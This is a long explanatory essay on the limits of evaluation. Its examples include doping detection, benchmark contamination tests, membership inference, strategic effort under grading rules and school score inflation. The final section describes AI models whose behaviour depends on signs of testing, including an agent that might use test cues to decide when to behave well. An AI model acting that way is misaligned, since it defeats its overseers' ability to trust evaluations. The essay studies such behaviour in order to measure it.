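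But his main theorem concerns states, and a student or an AI model is more like a process, which turns questions into answers. Aaronson shows that no such theorem holds for quantum processes in general. For example, a process on 41 qubits could contain an arbitrary table of answers to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) yes-or-no questions. Each use reveals at most 41 bits, so an evaluator would need more than ten billion uses to predict most of the table. A sample of 738 questions would show how often the answers were correct, but not which of the remaining answers were wrong. To predict those, she needs some reason to think the answers are related, such as the prerequisites in ALEKS or a limit on the program's size.

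### A guarantee for every property on a list

Aaronson's 2007 theorem allows the hypothesis to be wrong about a small fraction of measurements. *Shadow Tomography of Quantum States* (Aaronson, 2017) introduced *shadow tomography*, which allows no such exceptions. The experimenter has a list of M yes-or-no measurements and must estimate the probability of a "yes" for every one.

A teacher can check the same answers for a thousand properties, but measuring a quantum state can damage it, so an experimenter cannot reuse copies of the state as freely. Aaronson found a method for estimating M properties in which the number of copies needed grows roughly with (log M)⁴ × log D, where D is 2ⁿ for n qubits. He left open whether the number could be independent of D and still grow only with some power of log M.

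Grewal, Pelecanos and colleagues (2026), in *Pretty good shadow tomography*, and Jeronimo, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Free Polylogarithmic Quantum Shadow Tomography*, independently proved that a number of copies proportional to log M × log(M/δ) / ε² is enough, however large the state. AI models generated the proofs that Grewal and colleagues used. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the amount of data depends on the number of properties (M), the precision (ε) and the confidence (set by δ), but not on the number of states. Both results show that a suitable measurement exists, but neither gives an efficient way to carry it out.

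### Zebras and painted mules

Evaluators often say they know that a subject has a property even when their tests have not ruled out every rival. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be knowledge. In a well-known example by Fred Dretske, a father at the zoo tells his son that the animals in a pen are zebras. He seems to know this, since he knows what zebras look like and the sign reads "Zebras". But he hasn't checked for paint, and mules that the zoo had carefully painted would look the same, so they are in the same cell as zebras.

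Dretske thinks the father at the zoo knows that the animals are zebras but does not know that they aren't painted mules. *Epistemic Operators* (Dretske 1970) gives a similar example in which someone sees a red wall without checking that it isn't a white wall under red light. On the *relevant alternatives* view, we can know something if we rule out only the relevant alternatives. For Stine (1976), a painted mule is not a relevant alternative "in zoos of integrity".

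Vogel, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990), argues that the father does know that the animals aren't painted mules, because he knows that zoos generally show real animals and that painting mules would be a lot of trouble. Without this background, an animal's appearance is less convincing. A driver who stops beside a ranch in the American West and sees a striped, horse-like animal may well not know that it is a zebra, even if it looks exactly like the one in the zoo. Vogel's account is more useful to evaluators than Dretske's because they can write down their background knowledge and check it.

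Lewis (1996) argues in *Elusive knowledge* that someone knows a proposition if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those "that we are properly ignoring". Her evidence leaves a possibility open if all her experiences and memories would be the same in it. The possibilities left open are therefore much like a cell, except that the record includes everything the evaluator remembers as well as the test. Lewis in effect applies the cell condition after removing the states we may properly ignore.

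Under some of his rules, we may not ignore what is actually the case. Nor may we ignore any possibility that closely resembles it or another possibility we may not ignore. In Lewis's example, a traveller in a region full of fake barns happens to look at one of the few real ones. The traveller correctly believes that it is a barn but doesn't know it. Similarly, if most of a class has memorised a leaked quiz, a teacher may not know that an honest student with a perfect score can multiply, even though the student can.

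A high success rate also doesn't let an evaluator know the next result. Lewis argues that a ticket-holder doesn't know that he will lose a fair lottery, whatever the odds, because one ticket will win and his is just like the others. Similarly, an evaluator who has established that a subject succeeds 99 per cent of the time can be very confident that the next answer will be right, but she doesn't know that it will be.

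### Choosing the rivals

The relevant alternatives view may make knowledge too easy to claim, because an evaluator could declare inconvenient alternatives irrelevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* reports that there is no widely accepted account of what makes an alternative relevant. Some philosophers require it to be objectively possible, while others require only that we regard it as possible. If relevance depends only on what people regard as possible, an evaluator with little imagination will have fewer alternatives to rule out. Lihoreau uses "ignorance-based knowledge" for accounts in which knowledge depends on what we ignore. A driving school that certified its own pupils, for example, would have a financial reason to ignore the possibility that they had learned only the roads around the test centre.

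Lewis's rules place some limits on this. If a pupil really has learned only those roads, the school cannot properly ignore that possibility, so it does not know that he can drive elsewhere. Lewis also lets us ignore fewer possibilities when a mistake would be disastrous. A jury may still ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, but perhaps not if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

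These limits are less helpful in practice than they seem. An evaluator would need to know more about the subject's actual state to find out whether she has ignored it, and that is what she ran the test to learn. Lewis accepts that people may be unable to tell whether they are properly ignoring a possibility. The driving school can therefore use his rule to identify its mistake only after a pupil crashes.

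The objection is strong against an evaluator who merely announces which rivals matter. It is much weaker if she lists the rivals before the test, gives evidence of how common each is, and lets someone who would benefit from a failing result add to the list. On Lewis's view, a critic could still take away her knowledge just by mentioning a far-fetched rival, because nobody can ignore a possibility while discussing it. But Lewis says jurors should care less about whether they *know* than about how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt and whether to convict.

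The same is true of evaluators. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 students in a year group can multiply and get perfect scores on a quiz. If one other student gets a perfect score by memorising leaked answers, 600 of the 601 perfect scores are sound. If 200 others do so, a quarter of the perfect scores are misleading. The quiz and each student's record are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out from another source how many students saw the answers.

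### Where the reply fails

Some properties can't always be determined from test results, however many tasks the evaluator sets, because subjects that differ in the property can give the same answers. For example, if students who learned to multiply in different ways now answer every question alike, their answers can't show how each of them learned.

Others concern conditions that the test leaves out. In an example from Aaronson, an experimenter who makes only one kind of measurement on a qubit can't predict the results of another kind, no matter how much data she collects. When the untested conditions are rare, a tester may still be able to put an upper limit on the overall failure rate. If 2 per cent of driving is at night and a driver completes 300 randomly chosen daytime tasks without a failure, his overall failure rate is below about 3 per cent, even if he fails every time at night. But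 a low overall rate is of little use if failures at night are the ones that kill people.

Random sampling also fails when the subject behaves differently during a test. Suppose a driver keeps to the speed limit only when an examiner is in the car. The examiner could choose trips at random from all those the driver will ever make, but she would be present on each one. A driver who is always careful would produce the same record, whether she observed 738 trips or 738,000. To tell the two apart, she would have to observe the first driver without his knowledge.

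## Whether a test can show how an ability was acquired

Laufer and colleagues count a subject's history as part of its state, and evaluators often want to know about that history. A sports federation may want to know whether a medallist took drugs, and the buyer of an AI model may want to know whether it solved the problems in a benchmark or had already seen the answers.

Some past events change what a subject does later. For example, a student who only memorised the multiplication table up to 10 × 10 can't answer 7 × 13, but one who learned a method can. Their answers differ only on questions outside the table, and that difference will disappear if the memoriser learns the method too.

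Other events, such as having had a tutor, may not affect later answers. The teacher then needs some other *trace* of the past, meaning something that exists now and would be different if the past had been different. A student's memory of her tutor and a receipt for the lessons are both traces. The teacher can ask about the tutor, but must then rely on the student's honesty.

### What results show about training

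Athletes with equal sprint times, or equal careers, can have trained very differently. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, music and chess. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82 per cent did not do so as adults, and 72 per cent of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. About 13 per cent of all athletes who reached that level at either age reached it at both.

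Early success in sport strongly predicts later success. Fewer than 1 per cent of young athletes reach an international junior championship, and their odds of later reaching a senior one are about 49 times those of the rest. But an adult's success does not reliably show that she succeeded early. Knowing that a woman competes internationally raises the probability that she was a junior international from under 1 per cent to about 28 per cent, so she probably wasn't one.

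Athletes' results also give some evidence of how they trained, though the pattern is not what many coaches would expect. Compared with athletes who were only among the best in their own country, world-class adults had started their main sport later, practised it less and practised other sports more. On average they had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Among juniors the pattern was the reverse, and the better performers had specialised more.

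World-class athletes had practised other sports more than national-class athletes had, by about half a standard deviation (0.51). If the amounts of practice follow normal distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen world-class athlete had done more of it than a randomly chosen national-class one about 64 per cent of the time. A coach who used adult results to guess which of two such athletes had practised other sports more would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time.

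Güllich and colleagues considered whether regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, might explain these patterns. Regression alone would shrink an early lead but not turn it into a deficit, and the best adults had on average done worse when young than those who finished just below them. In chess, players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. That comparison involves only 24 players, while the evidence from sport covers thousands. None of this evidence proves that playing other sports causes success, but an evaluator who only wants to infer the past doesn't need to know the cause.

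### Finding past doping in present blood

Anti-doping laboratories try to determine from blood and urine whether an athlete has doped. The direct method is to look for the banned substance, which works only until the body has cleared it. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* describes the short detection window for some substances as the major limitation of this method. A substance's effects can last longer than the substance itself. For example, the hormone erythropoietin (EPO) makes the body produce more red blood cells, which stay in the blood after the injected hormone has gone.

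The Athlete Biological Passport, introduced in 2009, is a record of such effects over time. One of its measures is the OFF-score:

OFF-score = haemoglobin (in grams per litre) − 60 × √(percentage of reticulocytes)

An athlete with 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1 per cent reticulocytes, which are immature red blood cells, scores 90. After a course of EPO ends, haemoglobin is still high but the body makes fewer new red cells. With 165 grams and 0.36 per cent reticulocytes, the score would be 129.

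Healthy people differ a good deal in these measures, so the laboratory compares each athlete with his own past. As *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* explains, the expected range starts from population averages and narrows as the athlete provides more samples. A simplified model shows how. Suppose athletes' usual haemoglobin levels have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of τ = 8, and that each athlete's readings vary around his usual level with a standard deviation of σ = 5. After n samples, the range that should contain 99 per cent of his next readings extends on either side of the best estimate of his usual level by

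2.58 × √(σ² + 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²))

Before the first sample, this gives a range of about 126 to 174. After five samples with an average of 148, the range is about 134 to 162. A reading of 168 would be unremarkable in a new athlete but suspicious in this one. More samples can't narrow the range to less than about 13 grams on either side, because his blood varies from day to day. Small doses can therefore go unnoticed, and *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* confirms that the real passport lacks sensitivity to them.

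A reading outside the range doesn't prove doping. The real system sets its limits so that normal variation has at most a 1 in 100 chance of causing a flag. Laboratories collect more than 30,000 blood samples a year, so even if every athlete were clean, there could be around 300 flags. Officials can use a flag to decide whom to test next or as part of a case against an athlete. By the time *Future opportunities* appeared, the passport had led to findings of more than 180 violations.

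The passport also has to distinguish doping from other explanations. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes one of them: time at high altitude also stimulates the production of red blood cells. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* concerns a banned athlete with an unusual gene variant of uncertain significance. An inherited difference with a constant effect should already show in an athlete's earlier readings, but one that alters how the blood responds to altitude or training might not. After reviewing many of these factors, *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* judged the passport's individual limits "rather robust".

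### How much doping the tests miss

Only 1 to 2 per cent of the samples that the World Anti-Doping Agency oversees test positive. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) estimated from a survey of 2,167 athletes in 2011 that 43.6 per cent of those at the World Championships in Daegu and 57.1 per cent of those at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha had doped in the past year. According to Ulrich's university, Tübingen, 0.5 per cent of biological tests at Daegu and 3.6 per cent at Doha were positive.

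The survey used a method that protects people who admit to doping. Each athlete privately follows a random instruction to answer either the question about doping or a harmless one, such as whether a birthday falls in a certain part of the year. Nobody else knows which question the athlete answered. Suppose two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and half of the others truthfully say yes to the harmless one. If 46 per cent of all answers are yes, the harmless question accounts for about 16.7 percentage points. The remaining 29.3 points come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so about 44 per cent of athletes have doped. The researchers can estimate how many athletes in the group have doped without learning whether any particular athlete has.

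The calculation depends on athletes following the instructions. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) analysed a different survey from the same two events. It presented five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average count should be 2 plus the proportion who had doped. This gave doping estimates of 21.2 per cent at Daegu and 10.6 per cent at Doha, with wide margins of error. Petróczi and colleagues also estimated that about 32 per cent of the athletes at Daegu hadn't followed the instructions, and they warned against assuming that the higher figure must be closer to the truth.

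In their reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich and colleagues put the figures at "at least 30%" for Daegu and 45 per cent for Doha, and argued that the other survey's data were equally compatible with high rates. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, a broader review by Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), combined 34 studies and estimated that 22.6 per cent of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had ever doped. The review has not settled the matter, because many of those athletes competed at much lower levels than the ones in Daegu, and several of the reviewers, including Petróczi, had worked on the lower estimates.

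The true rates therefore remain uncertain by a factor of two at Daegu and five at Doha. Even so, the lowest estimate is about three times the share of positive tests at Doha and about forty times the share at Daegu. The comparison is rough because a survey covers a whole year and a urine test may cover only days. That difference is also the most likely reason for the gap, since the samples no longer contained traces of most of the year's doping.

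### Whether a model has seen the test

Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*. A contaminated model may score well because it remembers the answers. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect contamination without seeing the training data. The tester needs only the probability that the model assigns to any text.

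Their method uses the order of the questions. If the creators of a benchmark shuffled the questions before publishing them, every order was equally likely. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour the published order, but a model that has read it may have learned which question follows which. The basic test has three steps:

1. The tester joins the questions in their published order and finds the probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
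2. She shuffles the questions and does the same again, many times.
3. She counts the shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one, adds 1, and divides by the number of shuffles plus 1.

The test gives a *p-value*, an upper bound on the probability that a model that had never seen the benchmark would favour the published order this strongly. If the model assigns none of 99 shuffled versions a higher probability than the published one, the p-value is 1 in 100.

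To get a p-value of 1 in 100 billion this way, the tester would need about 100 billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues developed a faster version. The tester divides 1,000 questions into, say, 50 groups of 20 neighbours and shuffles only within each group. For each group, she subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published order, then uses a standard t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. A small difference that recurs in most groups is enough to give a very small p-value.

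They tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks. The method missed all three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In further trials, detection became reliable when the training data contained around four copies of a benchmark.

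Oren and colleagues also tested four well-known public models and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral, which had a p-value of 0.001 on one set of science questions, but they treated this result with caution because they had run dozens of tests. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied the same idea to 27 combinations of model and benchmark, and required a p-value below 0.00037 for each one to keep the chance of any false alarm at 1 per cent.

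The method detects only memory of the questions' order. If a developer shuffles or rewords the questions before training, the method may miss a model that learned every answer. It can also give a false positive if the benchmark's creators sorted the questions by topic, because a model may favour an orderly sequence it has never seen.

A negative result therefore means little unless the tester knows how likely she was to detect contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

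m ≈ (2.486 / αe)²

Here α is the fraction of the benchmark that the model has seen. The tester gives each question a score, such as the probability the model assigns to it, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen questions' scores. If e is 0.5 and the model has seen the whole benchmark, 25 questions are enough. If it has seen a tenth of the benchmark, the tester needs about 2,500, which is more than many benchmarks contain. If the model behaves exactly the same on seen and unseen questions, no number is enough. In trials, Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was unreliable at the small sample sizes it often gives, and they had to replace it with simulations of the test.

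Even proof of contamination doesn't show that the model needed to remember the answers, since it might have solved the problems anyway. An evaluator who cares only about the model's present ability can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on them, memory probably accounted for part of its original score.

### Whether one model derives from another

Training order can also reveal where a model came from. Suppose a developer suspects that a rival's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on models' tendency to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. The developer takes a large sample of passages from its training data, measures how probable each one is under the rival's model,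 and checks whether passages from later in the training order tend to be more probable. If the developer shuffled its data before training, an independent model should show no such correlation, except by chance.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance with a hundred passages, but it is about ten standard errors from zero with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had made by further training models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of them. They also found an apparent labelling error. The developers of one widely used Pythia model had documented that they trained it on a version of the data without duplicates, but the correlation with the order of the version with duplicates had a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

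This is strong evidence, but it depends on a record that few outsiders have. A company may not want to disclose its training data, although it could reveal the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. Recovering the origin of a text is even harder. When Kuditipudi and colleagues had only a model's writing, one method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed far fewer, but they had to retrain part of the original model several times.

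Later methods need less information about training but draw weaker conclusions. *Stemma* (2026) compares two models by their answers to chosen questions. It requires detailed access only to the suspected parent, and assumes that the other model's developer has not adapted it to evade the questions. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of candidates that should, at a stated level of confidence, include every true relative. The list narrows down the model's past but may not identify its parent.

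### Whether a model was trained on a particular text

An author may want to prove that a company trained its model on her book. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied the general problem of how to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Most methods rely on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text they were trained on.

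Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such evidence is usually unsound. To show that a model assigns the book an unusually high probability, the author has to know what probability the same model would assign it if trained without the book. Only the company could train that model, and doing so would be extremely expensive. Authors and researchers therefore use other comparisons, such as the probabilities the model assigns to texts published after its training ended. But those texts mention newer events, so the model may assign them lower probabilities even if it was never trained on the book.

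Zhang and colleagues show why comparisons with unpublished drafts can fail too, although drafts seem to be a better choice. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A company then trains a model on Wikipedia but none of her books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. A tester who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the model was trained on the novel.

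They recommend three sounder kinds of evidence. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word from a short prompt, coincidence is very unlikely. A publisher can also add a hidden statistical pattern, or *watermark*, to its texts before release, or insert a *canary*, a random string that nobody will quote or discuss. If the publisher chose the string at random from a set of N, a model that never trained on it has at most a k/N chance of ranking it among the k most probable in the set. A nine-digit string has a billion possible values, so the chance that such a model ranks it in the top thousand is at most one in a million.

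This also explains why the results of Kuditipudi and colleagues fit the argument. The developer in their study shuffled the training data at random and recorded the order, just as a publisher might choose a canary and record it. Nothing an independent company did could depend on that shuffle. A novelist whose book is ordinary has no such random choice to test, and she can't add one after the company has collected her book.

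In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) created the missing comparison for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training with some documents replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to include. The original model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements, so it showed how the retrained model would have behaved without them.

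Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average, but the effect varied so much that it rarely identified a particular document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the documents not used in training, the basic comparison detected only 3.8 per cent of those that were. If half the documents tested were in the training data, about 79 per cent of the flags would be correct. If one in ten were, only about 30 per cent would be. The best refinement, which used a separate threshold for each type of document, detected 31 per cent of the training documents.

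Training on a collection was much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a tester had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of the pairs, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Without the exact comparison, she would need 14 pairs if she could use a model trained on the same data in another order, and 87 if she had only the published model from before this stage of training.

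The experiment also supports the warning about Harry Potter. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not added also became more probable, because the model had been trained on similar ones. This increase was larger than the further increase from including a particular paper. Without the held-out partners, a tester might have concluded that the model had been trained on all the papers. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) makes a similar point about texts with close copies, where a positive result may show only that the model was trained on something very like the text in question.

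Traces of earlier documents also fade, with those from roughly the first sixth of this training stage retaining at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. But 89 per cent of the average effect survived the later training that turned the model into an assistant. Larger models tend to memorise more, so single documents may be easier to detect in them, but testing this would require a much more expensive repeat of the experiment.

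Creators of new benchmarks can avoid much of this difficulty by preparing the comparison in advance. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a way to reword questions before release so that a tester can later detect whether a model was trained on them. It also shows that a poor comparison can raise the rate of false alarms. A rival method, STAMP, assumes that a model with no exposure would on average assign equal probability to the public and private rewordings. This assumption was wrong on one benchmark, and the test's false-alarm rate was 15.8 per cent instead of the promised 5 per cent.

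### When a past event can be recovered

If a past event left no trace that the test can detect, the test results don't change the odds that it happened. If it did leave a trace, the evaluator still needs to know how probable the results would have been without the event. She can learn this only from a comparison, such as an athlete's earlier blood samples, shuffled versions of a benchmark, or a model trained without the document in question. If the trace is faint, the results may establish what happened to a group but leave each member's past uncertain.

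Teachers can use the same principle. Suppose a teacher suspects that students have been getting her answer keys. One of her questions is 8 × 91, and the answer is 728. She picks one of the 899 wrong three-digit numbers at random and prints it in the key instead. A student who hasn't seen the key has at most a 1 in 899 chance of giving that number, whatever mistakes he tends to make, so anyone who gives it has very probably seen the key. But a student who writes 728 may also have seen the key and corrected the error.

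## Subjects that prepare for the test

A subject can change her state before a test begins. A student can do this by getting hold of an answer key or by learning to multiply, and an athlete can do it by doping. According to Laufer and colleagues, a subject can pass if her effort can take her to any passing state, even if that state lacks the property the evaluator is looking for.

Suppose a student has ten hours to prepare. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to her score, and an hour of cheating adds 3. If the pass mark is 18, she can pass by studying for nine hours or by cheating for six. If the evaluator raises the pass mark to 24, ten hours of studying will earn only 20 marks, so she can pass the stricter test only by cheating for at least four hours.

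Errors from bad nights' sleep and lucky guesses tend to cancel out over a long test, because some lower scores and others raise them. Preparation aimed at the test pushes scores towards the result the subject wants. Suppose a student can solve 60 per cent of all the problems on the syllabus, but has practised one format so thoroughly that she solves 75 per cent of the problems set in it. Her score will typically be within about 4 points of 75 on a test of 100 such problems, and within about 0.4 points on a test of 10,000. The longer test gives a more precise estimate of how well she solves problems in that format, but the evaluator would need problems in other formats to estimate how much of the syllabus she can solve.

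Students differ in how much time and money they have to prepare for a test, and in how scrupulous they are about it, so some will gain more points than others. If everyone gained the same 15 points, an evaluator who only wants to rank the students could ignore the effect of preparation.

### Making study pay better than cheating

Preparation can also be the main benefit of a test, because some students would not study without one. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider an evaluator who cannot see how subjects spend their effort. They ask when she can choose a scoring rule under which subjects score highest by making the kind of effort she wants.

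In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both. Cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher cannot tell which of these the student did, but she can decide how much each mark counts towards the final grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan suppose that a unit of effort spent on cheating or copying contributes 3 to the mark it affects, while a unit spent on studying contributes 2 to each mark. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the student has ten hours and that marks rise in direct proportion to these contributions. Her final grade then depends on the weights:

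| Weight on test | Weight on homework | Ten hours studying | Ten hours cheating | Ten hours copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 80% | 20 | 6 | 24 |

A student can raise the test mark fastest by cheating and the homework mark fastest by copying. But studying raises both marks at once, so it raises the overall grade fastest when the test counts for more than a third and less than two-thirds of it. If the teacher graded on the test alone, cheating would raise the grade fastest. Setting twenty tests instead of one would not change this if the same hour of cheating improved all twenty marks.

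The marks alone are consistent with many ways of spending time, but if the student had only ten hours, the teacher can work out how she spent them. Getting 20 marks on each piece of work by cheating and copying alone would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, and any mixture with studying would also take more than ten hours. The student must therefore have spent all ten hours studying.

If cheating and copying each contribute 5 instead of 3, the student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying. She gets the same two marks and has 12 minutes left to raise them further. No choice of weights can prevent this, and neither can a more elaborate formula if better marks always earn a better grade.

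For this example, Kleinberg and Raghavan give an exact condition. The teacher can get the student to spend all her effort on studying if and only if

s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ ≥ 1

where s₁ and s₂ are what an hour of studying contributes to the test and homework marks, c₁ is what an hour of cheating contributes to the test mark, and c₂ is what an hour of copying contributes to the homework mark. The left-hand side is the number of hours of cheating and copying that it takes to replace one hour of studying. It is 4/3 when cheating and copying contribute 3, and 4/5 when they contribute 5.

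The same idea works for any number of activities and marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan look for the least effort, in any combination of activities, that would match or beat an hour of the wanted activity on every mark. If this takes less than an hour, a rational subject will put no effort into the wanted activity. They prove that if it takes a full hour, some weighted sum of the marks makes the wanted activity the best choice. So if no weighted sum works for a given subject, the evaluator has no reason to try a more complicated formula.

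The number of hours the student has and how quickly her returns diminish affect which weights are suitable, but not whether suitable weights exist. For instance, if extra test marks become very hard to earn near the top, the test may have to count for more.

The condition also applies outside schools. A review website might rank restaurants by ratings and customer visits. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food improves both measures, so a ranking that balances the two may make it worth hiring a better cook.

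All this assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each mark, and that the student calculates how to get the best grade. Students in a class also differ. Suppose an hour of cheating on tests earns Ann 5 points and an hour of copying earns her only 2, while for Beth the figures are reversed. An hour of studying earns either of them 2 points on each mark. Ann will spend all her time studying only if the test counts for at most 40 per cent of the grade, and Beth only if it counts for at least 60 per cent, so no single weighting works for both. Grading each student on the lower of her two marks would work, because neither could then gain by raising one mark at the expense of the other.

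*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to subjects who may not fully understand the scoring rule or how their actions affect their score. It also covers pass-fail tests. A pass mark changes the incentives, because the subject wants only to be reasonably sure of passing, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's student always wants a higher grade.

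Kleinberg and Raghavan argue against keeping a scoring rule secret, because people can learn much of it by watching the decisions it produces and because secrecy favours insiders. If nobody could influence their score, cheating would be impossible, but there would also be no reason to study.

### Score gains in schools

When a government rewards or penalises schools according to their test scores, teachers have a strong reason to prepare students for that particular test. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote seven kinds of preparation from *Measuring Up*, by the education researcher Daniel Koretz: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for the first three. Coaching and cheating can raise scores more than they improve students' knowledge of the subject. *Score inflation* is the part of a rise in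 scores that does not reflect improved knowledge.

Researchers look for score inflation by comparing gains on the high-stakes test with gains in the same subject on a test that has no consequences for the school. In the United States, they often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of students.

Koretz and Sheila Barron made this comparison for Kentucky in 1998. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state's own test but did not rise on NAEP. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on NAEP. In eighth grade, the gains were about 0.5 and 0.13. If NAEP is the better guide, nearly three-quarters of the apparent improvement in mathematics was inflation.

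In 2000, Stephen Klein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Texas. During the 1990s, the state's gains on its own test were several times as large as its gains on NAEP, which were no larger than the country's except in fourth-grade mathematics. The state test also showed a shrinking gap between white students and black and Hispanic students, but NAEP did not.

In 1996, Chicago's school district began holding back low-scoring students and putting low-scoring schools on probation. Brian Jacob found in 2005 that scores on the district's high-stakes test then rose sharply compared with their earlier trend and with scores in other Midwestern cities. But among younger students, the policy did not raise scores on a low-stakes state test. Jacob also found that teachers placed more students in special education and shifted attention away from science and social studies, which carried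 lower stakes.

Factors other than inflation could also explain these differences. Students may have made real progress on mathematics topics that NAEP barely covers, though this is less persuasive for Kentucky, which based its test partly on NAEP's framework. Students may also try less hard when a test does not affect them. Consistently low effort on NAEP would lower their scores without hiding their gains, but if they began to try harder only on the state test, its scores could rise without any extra learning or cheating.

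A third possibility is that different students took the test. Moving weak students into special education can raise a school's average if their scores no longer count. Chance differences between NAEP's samples are far too small to explain a gap like Kentucky's.

Together, the three cases are good evidence that gains on a high-stakes test can greatly overstate what students have learned, but weaker evidence about how much of the excess came from coaching, effort or changes in who took the test. The comparison also works only while schools have little reason to prepare for the second test. If Kentucky had started paying schools for their NAEP results, NAEP would have become a less useful check.

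### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

Training produces an AI model's state, and some of that training resembles the tests the model will later face. One result is benchmark contamination. Another is that a model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. *Evaluation awareness* usually means that a model recognises that it is being tested.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines evaluation awareness more broadly, as behaviour that depends on anything correlated with testing, whether or not the agent recognises the test. In one of its toy examples, an agent has to cross a grid without entering lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent meets in use. An agent that relies on the guardrails and fails whenever they are missing would pass every test. An evaluator who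 applied the 3/n rule to these 1,000 successes would put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, but the agent would fail half the time in use.

One agent may have learned the wrong cue, with no strategy for deceiving anyone. Another might use the guardrails to work out when to behave well. Both would produce the same test record, so an evaluator cannot tell from good results which agent they have.

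Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to agents whose behaviour may depend on signs of testing. If two such agents behave identically throughout a test but differently elsewhere, the test cannot tell them apart. The probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's questions and on how likely the agent is to give each response, and these are the same for both agents. An agent that behaves well under test may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

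This conclusion mostly follows from assuming that such a pair exists. The turnstile that jams just after a test ends is enough to show that finite tests allow for such pairs. But the problem is worse when an agent can notice signs of testing, because it can then answer *the same question* differently in a test and in use, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only when an examiner is in the car.

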